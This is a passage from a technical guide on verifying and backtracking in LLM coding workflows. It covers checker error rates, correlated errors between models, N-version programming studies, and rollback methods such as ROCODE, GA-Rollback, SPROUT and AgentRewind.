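If the loss from a wrong submission equals the gain from a correct one, this workflow should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. When the loss from a wrong program was four times the gain from a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

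Those models are old, and current ones would need fewer retries on such tasks, but the ceiling would remain. The *Odds Law* result implies that acceptance here multiplies the odds of a correct program by 10. On the hard problems, that raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1:1.9, so an accepted program is still wrong almost two times in three. Lowering that error rate would take a better test or a better model, not more attempts.

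### Independently written versions

When trusted answers are scarce, a workflow can compare two programs, as ChipMATE does. Engineers have long used a related method, N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on each output. It works best if the teams make independent mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed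 on the same input substantially more often than expected.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using coding agents from five systems to write programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed a 200-case screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

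Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agent systems and in all three languages.

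Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a trio could usually outvote. The shared mistake was much harder to remove. About 68% of trios never failed, but the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio.

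Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem for a workflow that compares two programs and accepts them if they agree. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing them would probably have revealed little or nothing wrong.

That experiment used a single specification, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest-style problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no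 difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. A builder who wants a second version should therefore get it from a different model rather than from a reworded prompt.

### How QualityFlow uses its checker

Hu and colleagues tested the three weaker kinds of check inside one workflow. QualityFlow works in this order:

1. A generator writes a program from the task and its sample tests.
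2. A code checker predicts whether the program passes the sample tests. If so, the workflow submits the program and stops.
3. Otherwise, a test designer writes up to 50 new tests, and a second checker discards those it considers wrong.
4. A debugger revises the program for up to three rounds, using error messages from the remaining tests. The code checker examines each revision, and the workflow submits the first one it accepts.
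5. If it accepts none, a clarifier explains the task again in light of the failed attempts, and the generator writes another program.
6. If the code checker rejects that program too, the workflow reverts to the first program and submits it.

Six variants of the generator's prompt run in parallel, which gives the checker more programs to choose from. Hu and colleagues attribute about four points of the final score to these variants and similar ones for the other agents.

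MBPP's rules forbid running the sample tests, because they are also the evaluation tests. The code checker therefore has a model work out the program's output step by step, a method the researchers call Imagined Execution. These are the results on MBPP's 500 problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Version | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Single call | 81.0% |
| Full workflow | 94.2% |
| Without the code checker | 80.2% |
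| With a yes/no reviewer as code checker | 78.8% |
| Without the filter for new tests | 93.4% |
| Without the clarifier | 93.8% |
| Without the final revert | 93.6% |

Removing the code checker lowered final accuracy by 14 points. Without it, the workflow sent every program through every step, including programs that were already correct. Accuracy after the first debugging round was 56.8%, compared with 93% with the checker. Later steps recovered most of the loss, but only brought accuracy back to about the level of a single LLM call.

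The final revert saved three problems, a number small enough to be due to chance. It had few opportunities to help, because the checker had already accepted a program for all but 26 problems.

The checker also had an unusual advantage on MBPP because it used the same examples that determined the score. On MBPP-EvalPlus, which adds tests that the workflow never sees, QualityFlow scored 79.9%, against 78.3% for a single call, a gain of six problems out of 378. The MBPP result is good evidence that a check can stop a debugger from breaking programs that pass known examples, but much weaker evidence that those programs are correct.

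Both Claude models in the study are several generations old. The benchmarks are old too, and a single call to Sonnet already solved 96% of HumanEval, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

### Tests that a model wrote

Hu and colleagues found that 62% of QualityFlow's new tests that reported an error were themselves wrong. This figure covers only the 81 problems on which the checker had rejected the first program, so the share among all model-written tests is probably much lower. But the 62% figure is the relevant one for debugging, because a debugger acts on the tests that report errors.

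The filter for wrong tests discarded 79% of them, but the published accuracy and precision imply that it also discarded about 84% of the sound tests, so the share of wrong tests among those that remained rose from 62% to 69%. The workflow still solved four more problems with the filter than without it, perhaps because the debugger received fewer false failure reports, or by chance. With the weaker Claude 3 Opus, the filter discarded 90% of the wrong tests and 75% of the sound ones, yet the workflow did slightly worse with the filter on most of the benchmarks.

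Filtering is difficult because the filter receives only the task and the test. It has to work out the right answer without a program to trace, which is much the same job as writing the test.

Model-written tests can work better for ranking programs than for directing a debugger. A wrong test does little harm to a ranking if every candidate fails it, but a debugger may change a correct program to pass it. *CodeCoR* (Pan, Zhang and Liu, 2025) describes a team of agents that writes several programs, tries to repair those that fail its own tests, and submits the one that passes the most. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team solved 86.6% of HumanEval. Without the agent that writes tests, it solved 45.1%, less than the 57.3% solved by a single call to the model.

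Ranking can't correct a misreading that the programs and the tests share. Pan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a list without duplicates, in order of first appearance. The plan leaves out the order. The program then uses Python's `set`, which doesn't preserve order. The tests check only that the duplicates are gone, so the program passes all of them.

### Simulating the program

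In QualityFlow's code checker, the model receives a program and an input, works out what the program returns, and fills in the missing value in a test such as `first_Digit(123) == ?`. Ordinary code then compares the model's answer with the expected result. The model never sees the expected result while reasoning, so it can't just agree with it.

Of the 500 programs generated by single calls, 95 were wrong, and the checker rejected 91 of them. It accepted 92.6% of the correct ones. Some of its false rejections came from small mistakes. For example, when the model was asked to trace a function that replaces "y" with "l" in "polygon", it answered "polgon" instead of "pollgon" and so rejected a correct program.

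A simulation can only catch errors that its examples expose. Both "banana" functions give the expected results on the three samples, so even a perfect simulation would accept both. Long programs, large inputs and outside services would presumably be much harder to trace than these short functions. A workflow should therefore run the code when it is allowed to. One HumanEval setting allows this, and running the sample tests scored 98.8%, compared with 97.6% for simulating them.

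### Asking whether the code looks right

Hu and colleagues replaced the simulation with a model that answered only whether the code was correct. This reviewer rejected 12 of the 95 wrong programs (12.6%) and accepted 91.9% of the correct ones, almost the same share as the simulation accepted. The programs it accepted were correct about 82% of the time, only slightly above the 81% before review. The complete workflow scored 2.2 points below a single call.

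A newer case suggests that capable models can still approve work too readily. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, used three models to review attempted solutions to an open mathematical problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three of the twelve attempts, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. The sample is small and no expert ruled on those three attempts, but the approvals were worded confidently, and one described the argument as "mathematically rigorous, complete".

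A reviewer often misses an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's errors.

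Some of the models also served as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated models that were more accurate. In a workflow, overrating produces false accepts and underrating produces false rejects.

Later studies also show models making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on a small set of science questions.

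Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so these percentages don't apply directly to code, where a program can go wrong in many more ways. Still, the experiments on independently written programs show the same general pattern.

Besides withholding the plan from a reviewer, a builder can ask the reviewer for an input on which the program fails. Ordinary code can then run the program on that input. The reviewer may still be wrong about the expected result, but a disagreement about one specific result is easier to settle than one about a general verdict.

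### Checks between stages

All of these checks judge a program or its tests. A workflow can also check plans and other intermediate outputs before the next agent uses them. CodeCoR's agents each produce several candidates and discard the weak ones. A model scores each plan 0 or 1 for clarity, relevance, conciseness and context, and the workflow keeps only plans that get all four points. Repair advice must meet the same standard. The workflow also discards malformed tests and code with syntax errors. If every candidate at a stage fails, the workflow keeps the best one so that the run can continue.

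Pan and colleagues report that without this pruning, the score fell from 86.6% to 77.4% on HumanEval and from 79.2% to 67.7% on MBPP. On HumanEval-ET, a version of HumanEval meant to be stricter, it fell by only 1.3 points, to 79.2%. It is odd that the score without pruning was higher on HumanEval-ET than on HumanEval, and this suggests that scores vary by a few points between runs. The main results also rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4, CodeCoR beat MapCoder by only 0.6 points on HumanEval.

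None of the pruning rules directly tests whether a plan is correct. The plan "Remove every occurrence of the character" is clear, relevant, concise and complete, so it would probably pass. Pruning of this kind can remove vague or broken outputs, but it will often miss a confident misreading.

*A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific checks. Its agents turn slow parts of scientific programs into designs for specialised chips. In one stage, six agents work in sequence to rewrite C++ code so that a design tool can process it. Each agent has a verifier that checks for errors particular to its phase, such as a pointer that the agent failed to convert. The agent must correct its work before the next agent starts.

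The researchers tested this stage on one function with Qwen3.5-27B. A run counted as a success if the final code compiled, reproduced recorded outputs and passed through the design tool. A single agent succeeded in 32.0% of runs. Splitting the work among six agents raised this to 57.5%, and adding tools that automate routine code changes raised it to 75.0%. With verifiers as well, 29 of 30 runs succeeded (96.7%).

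Nearly all of the verifiers' rejections came in two phases, which convert memory access and number types. In each, the verifiers rejected about 23% of first outputs. They rejected nothing in three other phases, although Nallathambi and colleagues say that a more complex function needed checks in some of those too.

Some of the gain may also come from more attempts. If failures were independent and the workflow could use the final test itself, rerunning each failed run once would raise success from 75% to about 94% without any verifiers. The verifiers' advantage is finding an error in the phase where it arose.

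A verdict is more useful if it includes the type of failure. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), the system uses the verifier's label to choose which work to redo. Code that departs from its specification goes back to the code generator, an error about an outside interface triggers new research, and a mismatch between agents leads to a new plan.

### When the check itself fails

Xu and colleagues found a fault in their own system that would be easy to reproduce in a code workflow. Their three reviewers had to approve a proof unanimously, and the system recorded a rejection if a reviewer crashed or returned something the software couldn't read. In 10 of the 12 reviews, one reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7, gave no usable verdict, so approval was impossible regardless of the mathematics. The runs finished normally, and their records looked the same as those of a genuine unanimous rejection.

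The rejections also affected what later agents read. The system kept a library of lemmas (small proved results) for its provers to consult, and extracted them from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews, all of them criticising rejected attempts. One reviewer wrote that a calculation gives 4/9, "not 5/8", to show that an argument failed. The library stored this as an established result, without the argument it was meant to refute.

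Of the 1,469 answers that provers received from the library, 174 cited at least one such lemma. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to worse proofs, and some of the lemmas were true but useless. The other 69 lemmas came from unapproved proofs, so they were not verified either. The experiment does show that material from a failed review can reach later agents without the context needed to understand it.

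In a code workflow, a reviewer might write "if the task meant remove all, the result would be 'bnn'". A later agent that sees only the second half could use 'bnn' as the expected result in a test. The record should therefore keep a review together with the output it criticises. It should also have a separate value for "no verdict", and several missing verdicts in a row should alert the operator. MAST's labels for missing and incorrect verification would help count such failures only if the logs distinguish them.

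### Estimating a check's error rates

A builder can measure a check before relying on it, using the same before-and-after records that give d and r. The check must not have access to the hidden tests either.

1. Run the workflow on a few hundred tasks with the check switched off. Label each revision harmful if it broke a correct program and helpful if it fixed a wrong one.
2. Give the check the same revisions without the labels. Record acceptances, rejections and missing verdicts separately.
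3. Divide the accepted harmful revisions by all harmful ones to get the false-accept rate, f. Divide the rejected helpful revisions by all helpful ones to get the false-reject rate, which is 1 − s if every revision received a verdict.

These invented results use the rates from the earlier example. Of 400 programs, 280 were correct before the revision. The debugger broke 70 of these and fixed 24 of the other 120.

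| Revisions | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Helpful | 24 | 21 | 3 |

The check has a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 12.5%. Using it would leave 294 correct programs, compared with 234 if every revision were accepted. The ratio f/s is 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.34.

The samples are small, so the builder should also calculate a range for each rate. Nallathambi and colleagues calculate their success rates with a simple Bayesian method that works equally well here. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k acceptances in n cases, the rate follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, which any statistics package can evaluate. The 95% range is about 0.05 to 0.19 for f and 0.69 to 0.95 for s. Even the least favourable ends of these ranges give a ratio of 0.28, so this check probably helps.

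A perfect record on a few cases is weak evidence that a check is reliable. If a check accepts none of 20 harmful revisions, the same method still gives a 5% chance that its false-accept rate is above 13%. With no false accepts in 60 harmful revisions, the 13% figure drops to about 5%.

The rates apply only to the combination that the builder measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge on known answers, because a judge is more lenient towards some models than others. A builder who replaces the programmer's model therefore needs to measure the reviewer again. The rates can also change between rounds, because the problems left after several failed attempts tend to be harder. The sample should therefore include revisions from later rounds.

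If the workflow combines two checks, the builder should run both on the same revisions and count the harmful ones that both accept. If two reviewers each accept 20% of harmful revisions, 4% would get past both if their errors were independent, but up to 20% would if they miss the same ones.

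## Choosing how far to go back

If the latest revision broke a working program, the workflow only needs to revert that revision. The choice is harder when the error began several steps before a check exposed it, because the workflow has to go back far enough to remove the error without discarding the sound work that came before it.

### A wrong plan at step 2

Suppose a workflow has to write a program that reports daily sales for a chain of shops in several time zones. According to the task, each shop's day follows its local time. The workflow takes seven steps:

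1. An analyst lists the requirements correctly.
2. A planner decides that the program should convert the time of every sale to UTC, the world's reference time, and keep no record of local times or time zones.
3. A programmer writes the function that loads the sales, following the plan.
4. The programmer writes the function that subtracts refunds.
5. The programmer writes the function that adds up each day's sales.
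6. The programmer writes the function that prints the report.
7. The workflow runs the tests.

One test includes a sale in New York at 23:30 on 31 March. In UTC this is 03:30 on 1 April, so the program counts the sale on the wrong day and the test fails. The error report points to the function from step 5, which calculated the wrong total. But rewriting that function doesn't help, because the loading function has already discarded the local time.

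| Return to just before | Steps to redo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | 1 | the same program fails the same test |
| Step 5 | 3 | a new totals function, still without local times |
| Step 3 | 5 | a new loading function based on the same wrong plan |
| Step 2 | 6 | a new plan, without the cause |
| Step 1 | 7 | a new plan, and a new list of requirements that could be worse |

The best choice is to return to just before step 2, although this also discards the refund and report functions, which were fine. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a workflow should return to the latest saved state that does not contain the cause of the failure. In the paper's system, a model first picks the part of the run that probably contains the cause, then compares short summaries of the saved states from that part. The system raised average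 success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points, though some of this gain may come from its other features, which decide when to go back and what to remember.

In practice the workflow rarely knows which state is the right one, but it can try a short return first and a longer one if that fails. Suppose the short return costs c₁ and works with probability q, while the long one costs c₂ and always works. Trying the short one first costs c₁ + (1 − q)c₂ on average. This is less than c₂ if

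q > c₁/c₂

In the example, returning to step 5 means redoing three steps, and returning to step 2 means redoing six. Returning to step 5 first is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. Returning to step 3 means redoing five steps, so trying it before step 2 is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 5/6, or about 83%. When two possible return points are close together, it is usually better to return to the earlier one.

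This is a rough rule. It assumes that all steps take the same resources and that the check will detect when going back a short way hasn't fixed the error. It also leaves out the risk that redoing a correct step will make it wrong.

### Going back within one program

The shortest backtracks happen while a model is still writing code. *ROCODE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a compiler to check the unfinished program after every statement, sometimes by running it on a test input. When the compiler reports an error, ROCODE deletes everything after the reported position and the model continues from there. If the same error comes back, ROCODE returns to the statement where the model's uncertainty was highest.

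It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A point of high entropy is a plausible place for an error, and the model can easily generate a different token there.

The model could write the same code again, so ROCODE penalises the path that failed. It multiplies the probability of each token on that path by 0.9^k, where k is the token's distance from the return point, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, the probability of a token ten places from the return point falls from 0.80 to 0.58. Probabilities close to the return point hardly change, which lets the model reuse a sound beginning.

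Jiang and colleagues compared several return points on HumanEval, using CodeLlama-7B:

| Return point | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Start of the program | 50.6% |
| Statement with the reported error | 51.2% |
| Least certain statement | 49.4% |
| Reported position first, then the least certain statement | 57.3% |

Neither signal alone did much better than a restart, but combining them gained about six points. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 50.7%, so discouraging the failed path mattered about as much as choosing the return point well.

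CodeLlama-7B is several generations old, and current models make far fewer errors that a compiler can catch. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. It would not help with the sales program, because every function in it compiles and runs.

### Checking after every step

Checking every step of a workflow can often catch an error before other work depends on it. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called GA-Rollback. One model, the generator, acts in an environment such as an online shop. After each action, a second copy of the model, the assistant, reviews the run so far. If it finds a mistake, it identifies the earliest wrong action and explains the problem. The system then resets the environment, replays the actions before the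 mistake, and lets the generator try again with the explanation.

Several limits prevent needless returns. The system caps how many actions it can undo at once and allows at most six returns per task. It ignores the assistant's feedback if the average probability of the feedback's tokens is below 0.93. In household tasks, the assistant also gives no feedback during the first six actions, because it might mistake ordinary exploration for errors.

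Li and colleagues compared GA-Rollback with Reflexion, an earlier method in which the agent restarts the whole task with written lessons from its previous attempt. These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-14B:

| Method | Number puzzles | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% |
| GA-Rollback | 17.2% | 89.6% | 41.2% |
| Reflexion | 18.8% | 91.8% | 39.6% |
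| Both | 23.6% | 92.6% | 45.2% |

Going back a few actions worked about as well as starting over with lessons from the earlier attempt, and combining the two worked best, possibly because going back a few actions corrects single mistakes, while restarting helps when the whole approach was wrong. The researchers note that choosing how far to go back remains difficult in household tasks, which have longer runs. None of the tasks involved writing code, and the models were small.

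Checking every step normally makes the next agent wait. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by starting the next agent immediately while a monitoring model examines the previous output. If the monitor detects an error with high confidence, the system returns to the point just before the faulty agent ran. It reruns that agent with the failed output and a diagnosis, then passes the corrected result to the later agents.

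With Qwen3-8B doing the work and Llama-3.1-8B monitoring it, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.699 to 0.744, and the score on MBPP rose from 0.650 to 0.744. On a set of mathematics problems, the average time was 15.0 seconds with monitoring and 15.6 without. The workflow without monitoring had an extra analysis step to make the amount of computation comparable, so the similar times don't mean that monitoring takes no extra time.

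When Llama monitored its own work, its average score hardly changed (0.581 to 0.585). Qwen gained almost as much from monitoring itself as from Llama's monitoring, so using the same model in both roles doesn't fully explain Llama's result. A more important reason may be that Llama was the weaker model and had to find its own mistakes. Qwen's self-monitoring was slow, however, at 22.7 seconds.

The drawback of monitoring in parallel is that later agents may already be building on the faulty output when the monitor flags it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the original workflow keeps running after the correction has begun, which wastes computation. The method also returns only to the agent whose output the monitor flagged. In the sales example, if the monitor missed the wrong plan and flagged the totals function, the workflow would go back to step 5.

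### One phase, then the plan

When it is unclear whether the code or the plan is at fault, a workflow can retry the code first, since that takes less work than replanning. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that does this when it builds data-processing programs. Planning agents divide the task into phases, and other agents write the code for each phase. When a phase fails, the system discards that phase's output, restores the data from the previous phase and tries again with different agents or hints. If phases keep failing (the threshold is two), the system returns to planning. It keeps its description of the data and a log of the failures so that the planner can avoid repeating the same strategy.

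A calculation shows why two could be a sensible threshold. Suppose 30% of failures come from a wrong plan, and retrying the phase works 60% of the time if the plan is right but never if it is wrong. Each failed retry then raises the probability that the plan is wrong.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the plan is wrong | Chance that another retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
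| 2 | 73% | 16% |

If a new plan always works and costs four times as much as a retry, retrying is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 25%. The workflow should therefore retry twice and then replan. If a new plan cost only twice as much, the threshold would be 50% and the workflow should replan immediately. These numbers are invented, but a builder can estimate the real ones from logs of failed runs.

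Khurana gives an example of a flawed plan that debugging could not fix. The task was to count the modern cities of more than 100,000 people that lie within 0.1 degrees of an ancient Roman city. This required comparing distances between two sets of data, but the first plan treated it as a simple filter. After 11 failed revisions of the code, the system returned to the planning stage, and the new plan succeeded. The whole run took 13 revisions, 21 model calls and about 13 minutes.

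In another small test, a model checked whether the final answer was plausible and triggered a new plan if it wasn't. On eight hard tasks, this corrected three of five wrong answers and left all three correct ones unchanged. Khurana doesn't compare the system with and without plan-level backtracking, so it is hard to say how much it adds.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

A workflow could skip this trial and error if a model could read the record of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. People had labelled each record with the agent and step that caused the failure. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

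Newer models probably do better than the ones in that study, but the task remains difficult. Yu, Yao and colleagues still consider looking for the exact step in a single reading unreliable. They argue that several decisions often cause a failure together and that neighbouring states may differ very little.

A workflow doesn't need to identify the exact step where the error began. In the sales example, restoring any state from before the planner's turn would remove the cause, and going back one step too far means repeating only one extra step. Attributing the error to the wrong agent is more serious. If the workflow attributes it to the programmer, it keeps the wrong plan and wastes the whole second attempt.

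A failed return also provides evidence about where the error began. If a rewritten totals function puts the New York sale on the same wrong day, the cause probably lies before step 5. The workflow should record where it returned to and how the next attempt failed, instead of treating each failure as new.

### Returning with a new first action

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, don't try to find the first wrong step. Their method looks for earlier points from which success seems possible and changes what the agent does next. They designed it to collect successful runs for training coding agents. It starts with an ordinary attempt at each task. If the attempt fails, the method continues as follows:

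1. The same model, now acting as an analyst, reads the task, the record of the attempt and the output of the failed tests. It writes down why the attempt failed, which work is still useful and which earlier points might lead to success.
2. Acting as a reviewer, the model compares the analyses of all failed attempts so far. For each new branch, it chooses an attempt and a point within it, then writes the agent's next turn, which consists of brief reasoning and the commands to run.
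3. The system restores the files and conversation from that point and runs the commands.
4. The model returns to its ordinary role and continues without seeing the analysis. The tests then grade the result.

The main experiments allowed two rounds, with up to four branches in the first and three in the second, and stopped once a branch passed. In the second round, the reviewer could return to the original attempt or build on a failed branch. The instructions favoured later points that still came before the decisive error.

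In the sales example, the reviewer might go back to just before step 3 and write a first action that makes the loading function keep local times. The wrong plan would remain in the context, but the new action would override its harmful part. A good diagnosis can therefore reduce how far the reviewer needs to go back.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks. The last column gives SPROUT's token use as a share of the tokens used by four independent attempts.

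| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | SPROUT | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |

With every model, SPROUT solved more tasks than four independent attempts and used about a third to half as many tokens. The comparison somewhat favors SPROUT, however, because its analyst and reviewer had diagnostic feedback from the same tests that determined the score, which the independent attempts did not use. Both scores count a task as solved if any attempt passes, so neither is comparable to pass@1.

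GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 85.8% to 53.1% when the analyst and reviewer learned only that an attempt had failed. It fell to 49.6% when they had the full feedback but the agent resumed without the new first action. Both scores are well below the 68.1% for four independent attempts, so returning to an earlier point doesn't help much if the agent has no reason to act differently.

These two variants also ran fewer branches than the full method (153 and 183, compared with 325), which probably explains some of the difference. But in another experiment, running just one branch with a new first action for each failed task raised the score from 46.0% to 68.1%, so the new action clearly matters more than the number of branches.

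The method worked best when it reviewed each failure before starting the next branch. With a limit of eight branches per task, running one branch in each of eight rounds solved 91.2% of tasks, while starting all eight after a single review solved 76.1%. Starting 32 branches after a single review solved only 77.9%. However, branches in successive rounds can't run in parallel, so this approach may take longer.

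Uncertainty was a weaker guide to where to return. For Qwen3.8-27B, a method that chose return points by entropy solved 71.7% of tasks, the same as four independent attempts. Similarly, in ROCODE, returning to the least certain statement did no better than restarting. A workflow without trusted tests could still use error messages or a reviewer's counterexample as feedback, but the SPROUT results don't show how well that would work.

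### How often agents go back, and how far

SPROUT reviews a run only after it has failed, but some agents can go back whenever they choose. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) measured how such an agent uses this ability. The agent writes proofs about programs in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. A proof is a list of commands, and the agent can keep the first part and replace the rest, so it is easy to measure how much it discards each time it goes back.

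In the standard version, the model writes a short explanation before each action, and this reasoning stays in its context. The researchers compared it with two versions that lack these explanations, one of which can go back only through a separate rollback tool. These are the results for GPT-6 Sol on 200 problems:

| Version | Returns per problem | Typical share of proof discarded | Returns that lasted | Problems solved |
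|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.45 | 67% | 88.7% | 119 |
| Without explanations | 2.4 | 43% | 65.0% | 115 |
| Without explanations, with rollback tool | 3.05 | 90% | 48.5% | 115 |

A return "lasted" if no later return undid the work that followed it. The measure covers only successful proofs, and it is biased towards agents that rarely go back, because the last return in a proof always counts as lasting.

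Without the explanations, the agent often made small changes that it later abandoned. With the rollback tool, it tended to discard almost the whole proof. It deleted `intros`, a command that sets up the start of a proof, 337 times. In about 90% of cases it put the same command back, so it was evidently going back further than it needed to.

The explanations made little difference to the number of problems solved here, but they cut the average cost from $0.21 to $0.09 per problem. The difference in success was larger on 80 Linux kernel problems, of which 46 were solved with explanations, 40 without them, and 35 with the rollback tool.

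Failing runs typically involved heavy backtracking. In the two versions without explanations, the average number of returns was two to five times higher across all problems than across solved ones. Backtracking may not have caused the failures, since a hard problem can lead to both. A builder can still use an unusually high number of returns as a signal to change the plan or stop.

Afonso and colleagues also forced a complete restart after every failed attempt, using a version of the agent that writes several commands at a time. The agent then solved 81 problems instead of 120, and the average cost more than doubled. This is strong evidence against restarting by default, at least when a reliable checker shows which part of the work is valid. Checks on ordinary code give less certainty, because a program can compile and pass several tests while implementing a wrong plan.

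### An early assumption that failed late

*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho et al., 2026) describes a real case that resembles the sales example. The paper's agent helps prove properties of computer chips by proposing facts, which a solver then checks. In one problem, it had to prove that two copies of a circuit for adding numbers always finish at the same time. The circuit loads its first number in one clock cycle and its second in the next.

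The agent proposed that both copies must hold the same second number whenever the first number was not zero. The solver accepted this for an early stage of the proof but later found a counterexample, in which the first number had arrived but the second had not yet replaced an old value. The agent went back to the goal it had been trying to prove and limited its claim to the cycles after the second number had loaded.

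The system kept all the facts the solver had proved, because they didn't depend on the abandoned proposal. A coding workflow could similarly keep functions that have passed their own trusted tests. In the sales example, it could return to the plan without rewriting the refund function.

Fan and colleagues ran ten problems with and without backtracking, and both versions solved all ten. The agent went back only twice, once on each of two problems:

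| Problem | Proposals without backtracking | Proposals with it | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding circuit | 67 | 23 | 356 s | 153 s |
| Processor | 43 | 11 | 1,704 s | 162 s |

The version that allowed backtracking finished 2.3 times as fast on the adding circuit and 10.5 times as fast on the processor, but each version ran only once per problem. On another problem, it finished 3.9 times as fast without going back at all, so the speedup on the adding circuit could be due to chance. The speedup on the processor is harder to attribute to chance.

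### When another repair stops paying

A workflow has to decide whether to go back or try another repair before it chooses a return point. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most of the models they tested lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. They describe this decline with an exponential curve and use it to choose when to stop debugging and start over. The rate of decline depends on the model and the task, so it is better to measure it than to adopt a fixed limit on attempts.

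In Khurana's system, the success rate was 65% on the first attempt, 82% after one revision, 91% after two and 95% after three. (Success here must mean running without an error, because far fewer tasks ended with a correct answer.) Each revision fixed roughly half of the programs that were still failing (49%, 50% and 44%). The gains shrank from 17 points to 9 and then 4 mainly because fewer failing programs were left, so the smaller gains are not a good reason to stop after the first revision.

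It is more useful to compare the repair rate among programs that still fail with the success rate of going further back. If a third revision fixes 10% of the remaining programs with one call, and returning to the plan fixes 45% with three, then returning to the plan is the better choice because it fixes an average of 15% per call.

The success rates of another revision and of a fresh start should be measured on the same failed tasks, which tend to be harder than the rest. Using the success rate of first attempts on all tasks would make a fresh start look better than it is. A builder can save a sample of programs that have failed twice, revise each one again, and separately rerun the same tasks from the plan.

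## Restoring files, context and other agents' work

To backtrack, a workflow has to restore the state it had at the point it is returning to. For a coding agent, this includes the files it was editing, the software on the machine, and the context it uses to decide what to do next. If other agents have already used the discarded work, they may have to backtrack too.

### Rewinding only the conversation

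In the sales example, suppose the programmer follows the wrong plan and runs a script that overwrites the times in the sample data with UTC times. The workflow later returns the conversation to the point before the plan but does not restore the files. The New York sale from 23:30 on 31 March is now recorded as 03:30 on 1 April. The restored context still describes the file as containing local times, which was true when the agent read it. Even if the new plan and program are correct, the sale will be put on the wrong day, and the agent will probably look for the bug in the program.

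Restoring only the files makes the data right again, but the context still contains the argument for UTC and references to functions that no longer exist.

### Rewinding files and context together

The main experiment on this question comes from Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*. Their system works as follows:

1. Before each model call, it saves the agent's context and a snapshot of the files in the working folder.
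2. If the agent decides that its current approach is failing, it asks for a list of up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each.
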